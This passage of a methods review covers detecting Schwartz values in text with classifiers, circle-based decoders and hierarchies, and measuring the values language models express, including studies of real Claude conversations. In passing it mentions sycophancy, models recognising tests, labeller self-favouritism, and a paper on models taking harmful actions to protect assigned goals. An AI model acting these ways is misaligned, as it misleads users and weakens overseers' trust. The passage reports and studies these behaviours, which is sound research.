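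Neighbouring values do seem to overlap in practice. Yeste and Rosso examined the errors their best classifier made on the 2024 news and manifesto sentences. For sentences about protecting society or respecting the law, it often predicted both societal security and conformity to rules, where the annotators may have marked only one. To test whether such errors were more common between values close together on Schwartz's circle, they counted how often the classifier missed one value and wrongly predicted another. The raw counts had almost no relation to distance around the circle (a rank correlation of −0.10), because common values are involved in many errors wherever they are on it. After they corrected for how common each value was, the correlation was −0.18, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. The ten pairs that the classifier confused most, relative to their frequency, were 3.3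 steps apart on average, compared with 5.0 for random pairs.

When an annotator cannot tell which of two neighbouring values a text expresses, marking both counts one idea twice. It would make more sense to choose one label, record the doubt, and treat confusion between neighbouring values as a small error.

The argument does show that one label can't record every value in some passages. How much this matters depends on how many passages express more than one value, and the largest dataset suggests that few do.

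### Why most labelled sentences have only one value

*Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports that 38,064 of the 74,231 sentences in the 2024 data express at least one value. These sentences have about 1.13 labels each on average. Only 4,417 sentences have more than one label, which is 6% of all sentences and 12% of those that express a value.

On this evidence, limiting a classifier to one label per sentence lowers its best possible score only slightly. A classifier that gave one correct label to every sentence that expressed a value, and no other labels, would miss about 12% of the labels but still have a micro-F1 of 0.94. Yeste and Rosso's classifier, which can give several labels, has a micro-F1 of 0.34. For this dataset, then, getting the first label right matters far more than allowing a second.

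The low number could come from the texts, from the short unit or from how people labelled them. The texts are a plausible cause, because 89% of the documents are news articles, and news sentences often just report a fact. The number also varies within the collection. Yeste and Rosso's figures imply about 1.05 labels per value-bearing sentence in text originally written in English and 1.15 in text translated from other languages. The share of test sentences that express a value also differs, at 28.3% for the English originals and 54.4% for the translations. But these differences could come from the annotation teams as easily as from the articles.

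The short unit is part of the explanation. The letter about the curfew has two sentences, the first about safety and the second about freedom. An annotator who labelled them separately would give each sentence one value, and the conflict would disappear from the data even if both labels were correct. By contrast, the average document in the 2024 collection has 28 sentences and about 16 labels. Even the most common value accounts for only 15% of all labels, so few of these documents could be about a single value.

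The effect of the annotation rules is harder to judge. Under the guidelines, annotators highlight the smallest stretch of text that expresses a value and assign it one or more values. But when Yeste and Rosso discuss their classifier's errors, they write that the annotation "selects a single dominant value". Both could be true if annotators were allowed to add a second value but rarely felt the need. Asking annotators to find the smallest stretch of text also encourages them to look for one clear expression at a time.

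By contrast, the rules for the 2023 arguments encouraged annotators to assign more labels. Yes-or-no questions made them consider each of the 54 narrow values. For the earlier collection that supplied about half of the arguments, they also had to choose at least one value and at most five per argument, according to Homayounirad and colleagues.

The published frequencies show that these arguments have more labels. The narrow value "have freedom of action" appears in 16.3% of the arguments, so its broader category, self-direction (action), must appear in at least 16.3%. Adding up the percentages for the most common narrow value in each of fifteen categories gives at least 1.4 category labels per argument. The true figure is higher because this sum leaves out dependability and all of universalism.

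The comparison doesn't show which cause matters most, because the two datasets differ in all three respects. The 2023 texts are arguments written to persuade, each includes a conclusion as well as a premise, and labellers had to consider every value. A cleaner test would have the same people label some of the 2024 articles twice, once by sentence and once by paragraph, and would ask half of those people about each value in turn. Until someone does this, 1.13 is best read as describing sentences labelled in this way, not as an estimate of how many values people express when they argue for something.

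### Measuring how far off a label is

A multi-label classifier usually makes nineteen separate yes-or-no decisions, one for each of Schwartz's values, and the usual scores treat every wrong decision alike. Allowing several labels therefore doesn't by itself account for how the values relate to one another in Schwartz's theory.

Yeste and Rosso measure errors by placing the nineteen values at equal distances around a circle and numbering them from 0 to 18. The distance between values i and j is the shorter way round, scaled so that exact opposites would be 1 apart:

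d = (2/19) × min(|i − j|, 19 − |i − j|).

With an odd number of values there are no exact opposites, so the largest possible distance is nine steps, or 18/19 (0.95). Suppose the correct label for a sentence is societal security, and a classifier gives it one label:

| Predicted value | Steps away | Distance | F1 for the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal security | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Personal security | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
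| Conformity to rules | 2 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Self-direction (action) | 8 | 0.84 | 0 |

A classifier that mislabels public safety as personal safety gets the same F1 score as one that mislabels it as independence. In a study of the curfew debate, the first error would hardly matter, but the second would put a letter on the wrong side of the debate. Reporting the average distance between the wrong labels and the correct ones alongside F1 would show this difference.

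Distances on this circle are approximate because the nineteen values aren't equally spaced in people's answers, and a small change in position can matter when a method uses a cut-off. Yeste and Rosso count two values as opposed if their distance is above 0.75, which means they are at least eight steps apart. Societal security and self-direction (action) are opposed by this rule, but personal security is seven steps from self-direction (action), a distance of 0.74. A letter about one street instead of the whole town would therefore not count as containing a conflict.

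### Choosing all the labels of a sentence together

Yeste and Rosso use the circle in a *decoder*, a program that turns a classifier's probabilities into a final set of labels. The decoder scores whole sets of labels and picks the best set, instead of applying a threshold to each value separately.

For each value it calculates a margin, which shows how far the probability p is above or below the threshold τ:

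margin = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

The margin is positive if the probability is above the threshold and negative if it is below. The score of a set is then

score = sum of the margins + bonus for neighbouring values − 0.2 for each opposed pair.

The bonus is largest for immediate neighbours, at up to 0.1, and disappears beyond two steps. The formula also has a penalty for long lists of labels, but tuning set it to zero. To save time, the program considers at most eight values per sentence and keeps at most five.

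Suppose a classifier reads the letter about the curfew, and societal security clears its threshold by 0.15 and self-direction (action) by 0.05. Separate thresholds would keep both values. The decoder compares four sets:

| Labels kept | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Societal security only | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Self-direction (action) only | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.00 |

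It keeps societal security and drops self-direction, so the writer's regret vanishes from the record, just as it did with a single label.

The decoder drops the weaker of two opposed values only when the evidence for it is slight. It keeps both labels if the weaker one has a margin above 0.2, which means a probability of at least 0.344 when the threshold is 0.30. Opposed values therefore require a little more evidence but are never ruled out. The bonus instead makes a neighbouring value easier to add. If personal security had fallen short of its threshold by 0.05, a full bonus of 0.1 for being next to societal security would be enough to add it.

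Two of Yeste and Rosso's examples show the kind of correction they hope for. One sentence concerns a political compromise over the retirement age for women, and its correct label is power (dominance). The thresholds added dependability and universalism (concern), which are on the far side of the circle, and the decoder removed both. Another sentence calls for allied countries to increase sanctions pressure. Its correct label is power (resources), but the thresholds gave only the neighbouring value, power (dominance). The decoder added the correct label but kept the wrong one.

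### What the decoder improves

Yeste and Rosso applied the decoder to DeBERTa-v3-base (2023), a small encoder they had fine-tuned on the 2024 sentences, and averaged the results of five training runs. Their "geometry cost" measures how well the labels fit the circle, and a lower cost means a better fit. It adds the share of false alarms that are opposed to every correct value, the share that are within two steps of a correct value, and the correlation between how far apart two values are and how often the classifier confuses them.

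| | Separate thresholds | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.2934 | 0.2943 |
| Opposed false alarms | 0.509 | 0.507 |
| Neighbouring false alarms | 0.191 | 0.195 |
| Correlation of distance and confusion | −0.137 | −0.154 |
| Geometry cost | 0.5634 | 0.5480 |

The decoder changed the labels of about 357 of the 14,569 test sentences (2.45%), so it could not have had a large effect. The fall in the cost comes almost entirely from the correlation. Out of every 1,000 false alarms, 507 are opposed to the correct values, down from 509.

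More than half of the false alarms count as opposed, which is surprising because a wrong label chosen at random would be opposed to a given correct value only about 22% of the time (four of the other eighteen values are that far away). A likely explanation is that the measure includes false alarms on sentences with no correct value, where any label counts as opposed because there is nothing to compare it with. If so, much of the first part of the loss is unrelated to the circle.

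The steady macro-F1 is not evidence for the decoder, because Yeste and Rosso selected for it. They report that they considered only settings that kept at least 99% of the original macro-F1 on the validation sentences, then chose the one with the lowest geometry cost. Macro-F1 could still have risen under this rule. If annotators seldom gave a sentence two opposed values, removing such pairs should have brought the decoder's labels closer to theirs. Macro-F1 rose by only 0.0009, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

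Yeste and Rosso put more weight on a comparison with two false geometries. They ran the same decoder with the nineteen values in random order around the circle, and with distances based on how often the values occur together in the training sentences. The geometry cost barely changed, to 0.5625 and 0.5628. The true circle did better than both by about 0.015, a significant difference in all five runs.

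This rules out the possibility that any tidying of the labels would have improved their agreement with Schwartz's circle. It is weaker evidence about the texts, because a decoder that rewards agreement with a certain order will naturally do better on a measure of that agreement. Macro-F1 depends on the annotators' labels instead, and on that measure the true circle beat the shuffled one by only 0.0008, with no significant difference in any run. The decoder therefore makes labels fit Schwartz's theory slightly better, without making them measurably more accurate.

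### Teaching the circle to a classifier or a chatbot

Using the circle earlier worked no better. In one variant, Yeste and Rosso penalised the encoder during training for giving probability to values far from the correct one on the circle. This reduced distant errors slightly, but a penalty based on a shuffled circle reduced them at least as much.

Another variant gave partial credit for values near the correct one, and macro-F1 collapsed to 0.165, probably because the credit spread too widely. A value at distance d from the correct label got a training target of exp(−d²/τ), where τ sets the spread. Even with the smallest τ tested, 0.1, an immediate neighbour had a target of 0.90 and a value two steps away had 0.64. The encoder would have been trained to treat tradition as almost certainly present in a sentence about public safety. A much narrower spread might work, so this result is only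 weak evidence against partial credit in general.

Yeste and Rosso also prompted Qwen 2.5 72B (2024) with a description of the circle, which said that neighbouring values are usually compatible and opposite ones usually conflict. The geometry cost of the model's labels fell from 0.576 to 0.563, about the same as the encoder's without the decoder. But the model also went from 1.07 labels per sentence to 1.50, compared with the annotators' 0.58, and its macro-F1 dropped slightly, from 0.243 to 0.240. The description seems to have led it to add neighbouring values.

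### Why gates and hierarchies can hurt

A stricter way to use the theory is to make decisions in stages. A *presence gate* first checks whether the text contains any value at all. A *hierarchy* looks for a broad group, such as openness to change, and then for the values within it. If the program finds nothing at one stage, it doesn't go on to the next, so it can't recover a value that an earlier stage missed.

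*Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* sets out the problem as an inequality. A hard gate can only remove labels, so for any value,

recall with gate = recall without gate × share of those correct labels that the gate lets through.

A gate lets through, at most, all the sentences a classifier correctly finds, so it can never raise recall. Suppose 100 sentences express self-direction and a classifier finds 50 of them. If the gate for openness to change opens for 80% of those 50, 40 remain. If a presence gate before it lets through 90% of those 40, 36 remain.

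A gate can still raise F1 by removing false alarms, but it has to remove many of them. Suppose the classifier's 50 correct labels come with 75 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.44. If the openness gate cuts the correct labels to 40, it must also cut the false alarms to 40 just to keep F1 at 0.44.

A presence gate did not improve classification in the January 2026 study by Yeste and Rosso, which compared two classifiers with the same additional word-list features. The one that labelled every sentence directly had a macro-F1 of 0.316, and the one behind a gate had 0.302. The gate may not account for the whole difference, because the second classifier had also trained only on sentences that express a value and so had not learned to recognise those that express none.

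The study of higher-order groups tested hierarchies with eight overlapping groups, including Schwartz's four. Direct labelling was significantly better for the values in four of the eight groups, and the hierarchy was significantly better for none. For the self-enhancement values, for example, macro-F1 was 0.338 with direct labelling and 0.320 with the hierarchy. The hierarchy scored higher only for self-transcendence (0.307 against 0.302), a difference that could easily be chance. The results come from single training runs, and the researchers advise caution about differences of one or two points.

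Gates can also seem to help more than they do. With a presence gate in front of the classifier for two of the broad groups, the score on the validation sentences rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but the higher score was calculated only on sentences that passed the gate. That leaves out the sentences the gate wrongly rejected and most of the empty ones that cause false alarms. On the full test set, the score was 0.58 with or without the gate. Anyone comparing staged classifiers should therefore score the final labels on all the sentences.

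For a text about a conflict, a hierarchy can be biased as well as inaccurate. Openness to change appears in about 8% of the sentences and conservation in about 20%, and the best detector had an F1 of 0.34 for openness and 0.50 for conservation. With gates this uneven, the letter about the curfew would be more likely to keep its security label than its freedom label. Across a whole collection, this would make people appear to care less about freedom than they do.

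This isn't evidence against hierarchies that pass on a probability instead of a yes or no. A gate that assigned openness a 40% probability could lower the probability of self-direction without setting it to zero. The study didn't test this but recommends it as the next step. The decoder also adjusts the evidence without discarding it.

### Whether the circle holds within a text

The circle describes how priorities differ between people. People who give security unusually high priority tend to give self-direction unusually low priority, but that doesn't mean they avoid mentioning self-direction. So both the decoder and the hierarchies are making a further assumption, that the same structure applies to the values in one sentence.

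In the hundred letters about the curfew, every writer who puts security first puts self-direction second, and vice versa. The writers' priorities are perfectly opposed, exactly as the theory describes, yet both values appear in every letter. A decoder that treated the two values as unlikely to appear together would therefore be wrong about every letter.

Real arguments contain such pairs too. Of the five two-label examples in the 2023 dataset's paper, two combine values that are opposed under Yeste and Rosso's rule. In one, from *The New York Times*, the writer says that courts upheld broad state powers when epidemics threatened white Americans and people with political influence. Its labels are power (dominance) and universalism (concern), which are eight steps apart. The labels occur together because the writer is objecting to an unfair use of power. Two examples can't show how common such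 pairs are, but they show that an opposed pair may be central to a sentence's meaning.

There is better evidence that neighbouring values on the circle resemble each other in writing than that opposed values rarely appear together. Classifiers confuse neighbouring values more than distant ones, once frequency is taken into account, so it is reasonable to treat those errors as small. But this doesn't show that opposed values rarely appear together, and a method could reward neighbouring values without penalising opposed ones.

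Yeste and Rosso acknowledge that a badly specified circle could suppress real conflicts between values, so they chose a small penalty over a ban. A larger problem may be that they merge "attained" and "constrained" into one label before using the circle. According to Schwartz's theory, an act that serves security tends to work against self-direction. A letter in which a curfew attains security and constrains self-direction fits that prediction, but the decoder penalises it. Under the theory, it would be more surprising for the curfew to increase both values.

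A decoder that kept the stances could penalise opposed values only if they had the same stance, and reward them if they had different ones. To test this idea, a researcher could use the existing 4,417 sentences with more than one label and count how often opposed values have different stances and how often neighbouring values share one. If both are common, the circle does hold within texts, but it describes which values share a stance rather than which values appear.

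## Inferring the author's values from text, including a model's own output

A reader who labels the curfew letter "societal security" is describing the letter. To conclude that its writer values security, the reader has to assume that the writer was speaking for themselves, that the topic did not force them to mention security, and that they would show the same concern in other writing. Any of these assumptions can be false. A press officer might have written the letter for the council. Almost any letter about a curfew has to mention safety. Someone whose house was burgled last week may write mostly about security for a month, then return to other topics.

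A passage is strong evidence that its author prizes a value only if people who prize that value would write such a passage much more often than people who don't. Suppose half of a town's residents prize security. In a letter about the curfew, 90% of those who prize security would mention safety, but so would 80% of the others. A mention of safety therefore raises the probability that the writer prizes security only from 50% to 53%, or 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8). In a letter about a music festival, 30% of those who prize security would mention safety, compared with 6% of the others, so a mention raises the probability from 50% to 83%. A value that an author brings up unprompted is therefore much better evidence than one that most people would mention when writing about the same subject.

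### Comparing questionnaires with people's own essays

In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) tested whether people's writing about their values predicts more than a questionnaire does. In 2014, they asked 767 people online to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. The participants also filled in the Schwartz Value Survey.

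A program grouped words into themes when they tended to occur in the same essays. It found 16 themes in the essays about values, such as religion, honesty and work, and 27 in the essays about the week, such as chores, gaming and pet care. A person's score for a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it. Boyd and colleagues counted a value and a behaviour as linked if one explained at least 1% of the variation in the other, a correlation of at least 0.1.

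The questionnaire scores were linked to 6 of the 27 behaviour themes, and the themes from the values essays were linked to 14. Only relaxation and meetings were linked to the questionnaire alone. Most of these links are weak, but chance explains few of them. With 767 people, unrelated scores would correlate this strongly in about 0.6% of cases, or two or three of the 432 pairs of essay themes.

The comparison favours the essays over the questionnaire, though, because the value themes and behaviour themes are both word counts from the same person in the same survey. A writer's vocabulary can create a link by itself. For example, "friend" belongs to both a value theme about social life and a behaviour theme about enjoyment. The behaviours are also only what people chose to report, and nobody observed them.

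In a second study, Boyd and colleagues applied the value themes to the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users. This time, they removed from the behaviour themes any words that also appeared in the value themes. The value themes still had many links to what people posted about, while questionnaire scores, available for 1,260 users, had few. Shared words therefore can't fully explain the value themes' links, but a shared writing style could still explain part of them.

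A value score can depend on very few words. One participant scored 4.76% on the work theme, more than four times the average. The essay has 84 words, so only four of them counted toward the score. Judging by the theme's published examples, these are "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", one of them in the phrase "hoping for the best".

### Scoring short statements instead of words

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics with Large Language Models*, replaced word counts with a language model's judgements. Their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), works as follows:

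1. GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) splits a text into short evaluative statements that make sense on their own, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities."
2. A second model, which Ye and colleagues fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B (2024) and named ValueLlama, judges whether each statement is relevant to each value and whether it supports or opposes it. The score is the probability of "support" minus the probability of "oppose". If the statement is irrelevant or neutral, it gets no score for that value.
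3. A program averages an author's scores for each value.

In a test on 200 questionnaire items about values that were not in its training data, ValueLlama judged relevance correctly 90.0% of the time and support or opposition 91.5% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo (2023) scored 79.8% and 87.5%. Statements from blogs are probably harder to judge, because psychologists write questionnaire items to express one value clearly.

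The averaging step is a bigger limitation. If one blogger writes forty approving statements about tradition, another writes one, and ValueLlama gives each statement a 0.9, both bloggers score 0.9. GPV therefore measures how favourably an author writes about a value, but not how often. Since most people approve of most values, the average is a poor guide to an author's priorities. Reporting the number of statements alongside it would help.

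Ye and colleagues tested GPV on 791 blogs. Of 48,888 scores for single statements, 86.6% pointed in the same direction as the author's average for that value. They take this as evidence of stability, but if most bloggers approve of a value, a statement will usually match another blogger's average too. A more informative test would check whether statements match their own author's average more often than other bloggers' averages.

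They also compared GPV with the Personal Values Dictionary. The correlations between the two methods' scores for Schwartz's four broad groups of values ranged from 0.04 to 0.09. Ye and colleagues accept that these are weak but note that they are positive, as the theory predicts. With 791 blogs, though, a correlation below about 0.07 is indistinguishable from zero, and only the one for self-enhancement is higher than that.

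The low agreement may be due to errors in the dictionary method. In one blog post, it counted the word "money" towards power when the writer mentioned picking some up, and it missed the value of achievement in the writer's delight at a teacher's praise. GPV handled both correctly. One example can't show which method is better overall, but agreement this low means that at least one of them measures individual bloggers badly.

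### Applying the method to 17 models

To measure models' values, Ye and colleagues had another language model write questions meant to bring out particular values, then ran GPV on the answers. They tested 17 models and correlated the scores for Schwartz's ten values across them. With GPV, neighbouring values on the circle correlated positively and distant ones negatively. With questionnaires, almost all the correlations were positive, probably because some models give high ratings to everything. Centring the questionnaire scores did not produce the expected pattern.

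GPV scores also predicted which models were safer with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for questionnaires. But for this test, Ye and colleagues applied GPV to answers to 100 prompts from the same collection as the safety benchmark. A model that refuses dangerous requests will express caution in those answers and also score well on the benchmark. GPV may therefore have predicted safety behaviour from another sample of the same behaviour, an advantage the questionnaires lacked.

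The fit to Schwartz's circle has a similar problem. Ye and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama learned during training how values relate to one another, and that this makes its measurements more coherent. That may help it label an unclear sentence, but it also means the circle could come from ValueLlama and not from the 17 models.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Place the values around a circle, with value i at angle θᵢ. Suppose that whenever a statement expresses the value at angle φ, the labeller gives every value i a score of

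cos(θᵢ − φ).

The expressed value gets 1, its opposite gets −1, and values a quarter of the way round get 0. An author's average for value i then has the form

R cos(θᵢ − ψ),

where ψ is the overall direction of the author's statements and R is how strongly they lean that way. Now give every author a random set of statements, so that none of them has any priorities. By luck, each set will lean slightly in some direction. Across many such authors, the correlation between values i and j is

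r = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ),

which is a perfect circle. This is the formula that explained Rozen and colleagues' results with value anchors, but here chance does the work of the anchor.

ValueLlama gives no score when it classifies a value as irrelevant, so the real effect should be smaller. A researcher could measure it by randomly splitting each model's answers into two halves and correlating the score for one value in the first half with the score for another value in the second. In the calculation above, these correlations would be zero, because chance affects the two halves independently. If the circle still appeared in these correlations, it would have to come from something consistent in each model's answers.

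### Values in real conversations with Claude

Questions designed to bring out values may produce answers that a model rarely gives in ordinary use. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) therefore studied real conversations with Claude, made by their employer, Anthropic. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and used a Claude model to remove those that needed only facts, which left 308,210. About 91% of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024).

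The same model then read each conversation and listed the values in Claude's replies, in one to four words each. Huang, Durmus and colleagues told it to look for values that Claude endorsed, introduced or implied by redirecting a request, but didn't give it a fixed list. It found 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

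They also had it classify how Claude responded to the values that users expressed:

| Claude's response | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No user values to respond to | 35.7% |

When users expressed values, Claude supported them about 66% of the time, reframed them 10% of the time and resisted them 8%. Reframing was most common in conversations about mental health and relationships. Strong resistance occurred mostly when users seemed to be seeking harmful or explicit content and expressed values such as "rule-breaking".

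Many of the 3,307 labels are closer to standards for good work than to Schwartz's values. As an example, Huang, Durmus and colleagues ran the extraction on a public chatbot conversation in which a user wants shorter titles for products such as artificial cakes. The extraction labelled the assistant's replies with helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, and the user's messages with clarity, conciseness and efficiency. Two of the assistant's four values were already in the user's request. A stricter prompt, limited to values the assistant explicitly stated, found none.

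When Claude supported a user's values, the two expressed at least one of the same values in 20.1% of conversations, compared with 1.2% when Claude strongly resisted them. The researchers leave open whether this overlap is appropriate responsiveness or *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Six people checked the extraction on 80 conversations and approved the labels for Claude's values 98.8% of the time. They were told to think of their own labels for each conversation, but they judged the model's list rather than labelling the text blind. The researchers did not measure whether the six agreed with one another. The true accuracy could be lower, as with other labels that people only have to approve.

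### Comparing newer Claude models

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) deals with some of these problems. It covers 309,815 conversations from May 2026, split equally across Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (all 2026) and across 20 languages. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 and had a model mark each one as present or absent. They then adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.

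The researchers built four axes from values that tended to appear together. Each axis runs between two groups of values, such as warmth and rigour. On the axis from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations from the average towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If positions on this axis are roughly normally distributed, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A single conversation is therefore weak evidence of which model produced it. All four axes together explain 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments.

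The results also show why a sample needs variety. Claude expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and more rigour in English and Russian. A study that sampled only English conversations would have misrepresented the values Claude expresses in Hindi.

Anthropic notes that the profiles match what users and its own staff say about the models. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* (2026), this isn't an independent check, because Anthropic had itself described the models in similar terms. Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, also assigned the labels for all three. The researchers tested for language bias with 800 translated conversations but could not rule it out.

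### Forcing a choice between two values

Most conversations don't require a model to give up one value for another, so they reveal little about its priorities. To create such conflicts, researchers in a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog took pairs from the list of 3,307 values and wrote scenarios in which it was hard to satisfy both. They measured how much twelve leading models disagreed, and found many cases in which the models handled the conflict differently.

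How much a choice shows about a model's values depends on how its options are labelled. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas covering 301 values. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. The dataset labels disclosure with honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and silence with self, independence and privacy. A model that recommends disclosure is counted as favouring all six of the first group, even if only honesty influenced its answer.

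*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) avoids this by having a language model name the dominant value behind each option. This makes the conflict clearer but ignores secondary values that may have influenced the decision. Another solution is to keep several labels per option but use many dilemmas that combine the values differently. If a model recommends the honest option whether or not compassion also supports it, compassion can't fully explain its choices.

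If a dilemma names the values, a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* instructed GPT-4o (2024) to write dilemmas that convey the value through the story without naming it. This makes the purpose less obvious, although a capable model could still infer it.

A value's share of wins also depends on its opponents. If security mostly competes with power and honesty mostly with benevolence, security may win more often than honesty without being the stronger value. To avoid this, the researcher can pair every value with every other equally often, or estimate a strength for each option from all the choices together. Mazeika and colleagues estimated strengths with a Thurstonian model, which treats each option's strength as varying randomly around an average. The choice between two options is more predictable when their averages are further apart.

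Even a well-designed forced choice may not predict what a model writes at length. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models' priorities shifted between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. It is therefore worth having a model write ordinary advice on some of the same dilemmas and asking readers to judge which option the advice favours. The readers also need a category for advice that favours neither, because advisers often decline to choose, which a forced choice does not allow.

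### Controlling for other sources of a value

A value in a model's output can come from many places besides the model's own tendencies. The main ones have practical controls:

| Source of the value | Control |
|---|---|
| The user's message | Label the message first and set aside the values it contains. Also send a version in which the user leans the other way |
| System instructions, which a developer gives the model before the conversation | Repeat the test without them and with different ones, and credit the model only with what persists |
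| Role-play | Exclude stories and assigned characters, or label only what the model writes outside the role |
| Quotation and ghost-writing | Exclude summaries, translations and edits, and label only claims in the model's own voice |
| Refusals | Report them separately, and compare models on prompts that both answered |
| The labelling model's biases | Add a labeller from another developer, and have people label a sample without knowing which model wrote it |

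Ghost-writing made values hard to attribute in *Values in the Wild*. If Claude writes a prayer for a user, "religious devotion" describes the prayer, but it is doubtful whether it describes Claude. The classifier also tended to record strong support for users' values when they asked for persuasive text, such as social media posts, although Claude was only doing what they had requested. The stricter prompt for stated values is useful here because it excludes text that the model merely edited and text that is only as value-laden as the request requires.

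Refusals can distort a comparison between models in either direction. Huang, Durmus and colleagues count any refusal as strong resistance, and "harm prevention" is one of the values that Claude typically expresses when it resists. Suppose model A refuses 10% of prompts and model B refuses 2%, each time with a standard sentence about avoiding harm. A will appear to value harm prevention five times as much, even if the two give identical advice on everything else. Leaving out each model's refusals separately would leave A with milder prompts than B. Comparing only the prompts that both models answered avoids this.

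A labeller's biases matter most when they favour one of the models. Huang, Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness, but add that it may also understand another Claude model's answers better. Adding "helpfulness" to an extra 10% of every model's answers leaves the difference between models unchanged, but doing so only for models from the labeller's own family creates a difference. Hiding the model's name is not enough to prevent this, because the style of an answer can reveal its source.

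To detect such favouritism, a researcher can have a labeller from each model's family label both models' answers. For example, the labeller from A's family might find honesty in 40% of A's answers and 30% of B's, while the labeller from B's family finds it in 33% and 31%. The gap is 10 points with one labeller and 2 with the other, so at least one of them is treating the two models differently. The researcher then needs human labels to decide which. Some human labels are worth collecting even if the gaps match, because both labellers could share a bias from similar training data.

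### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether model A or model B is more concerned with personal security. They give both models the same 200 requests for advice, with no system instructions. Using the same requests removes differences in what users ask, which Anthropic could only adjust for statistically. The comparison also uses answers the models write themselves, rather than the probabilities of prewritten ones.

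The researcher first labels the values in each request. *VAL-Bench* (2025) starts similarly. It has GPT-4.1 (2025) list up to five values for a prompt, then checks which of them a response acknowledges or demonstrates. Here, the researcher instead looks for values in the response that are not on the list.

One user writes to two models, "I'm leaving my office job to open a bakery because I want to be my own boss. What should I do first?" The request expresses self-direction. Both models encourage the user's independence, but this doesn't count as a value the models added because the user brought it up. Model A suggests inventing a cake that no other shop sells, which adds the value of stimulation. Model B recommends saving six months of living expenses before resigning, which adds personal security.

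Security turns out to be present in 60 of the 200 requests. These are invented results for the whole set:

| Answers that support personal security | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| When the request already expresses it (60 requests) | 55 | 34 |
| When the request doesn't (140 requests) | 21 | 42 |
| Total | 76 | 76 |
| Share of the 140 requests with security added | 15% | 30% |

A mostly repeats the user's concern for security, while B raises security twice as often as A when the user has not. A simple count would not show this difference because the totals are equal.

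To check whether this could be luck, the researcher compares the models request by request. Suppose both add security on 14 of the 140 requests, only A does on 7, and only B does on 28. If the models were equally likely to add it, the 35 requests on which they differ should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 7 would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries.

Mistakes in labelling the requests are unlikely to explain B's lead. If the labeller missed security in some requests, responses that echoed the user's concern would count as introducing it. A echoes security more often than B, so this error would raise A's score more and understate B's lead.

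Answer length is a more serious concern. If B writes longer answers and adds an average of 3 new values of any kind per request, while A adds 1.5, then security makes up 10% of the new values for both models. In that case, B adds security more often only because it adds more values overall. The researcher should also report security's share of all new values, or repeat the test with a fixed answer length.

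Counting only new values also leaves out cases where the model shares the user's value. Model A may favor security but have no reason to raise it when the user already has. To test this, the researcher can rewrite the 60 requests that express security so that the user dismisses it, for example by planning to spend all their savings on the bakery. If A still warns about the risk, its earlier support for security was not just a repetition of the user's view. If A instead praises the user's boldness while B still recommends savings, there is much stronger evidence that B puts more weight on security.
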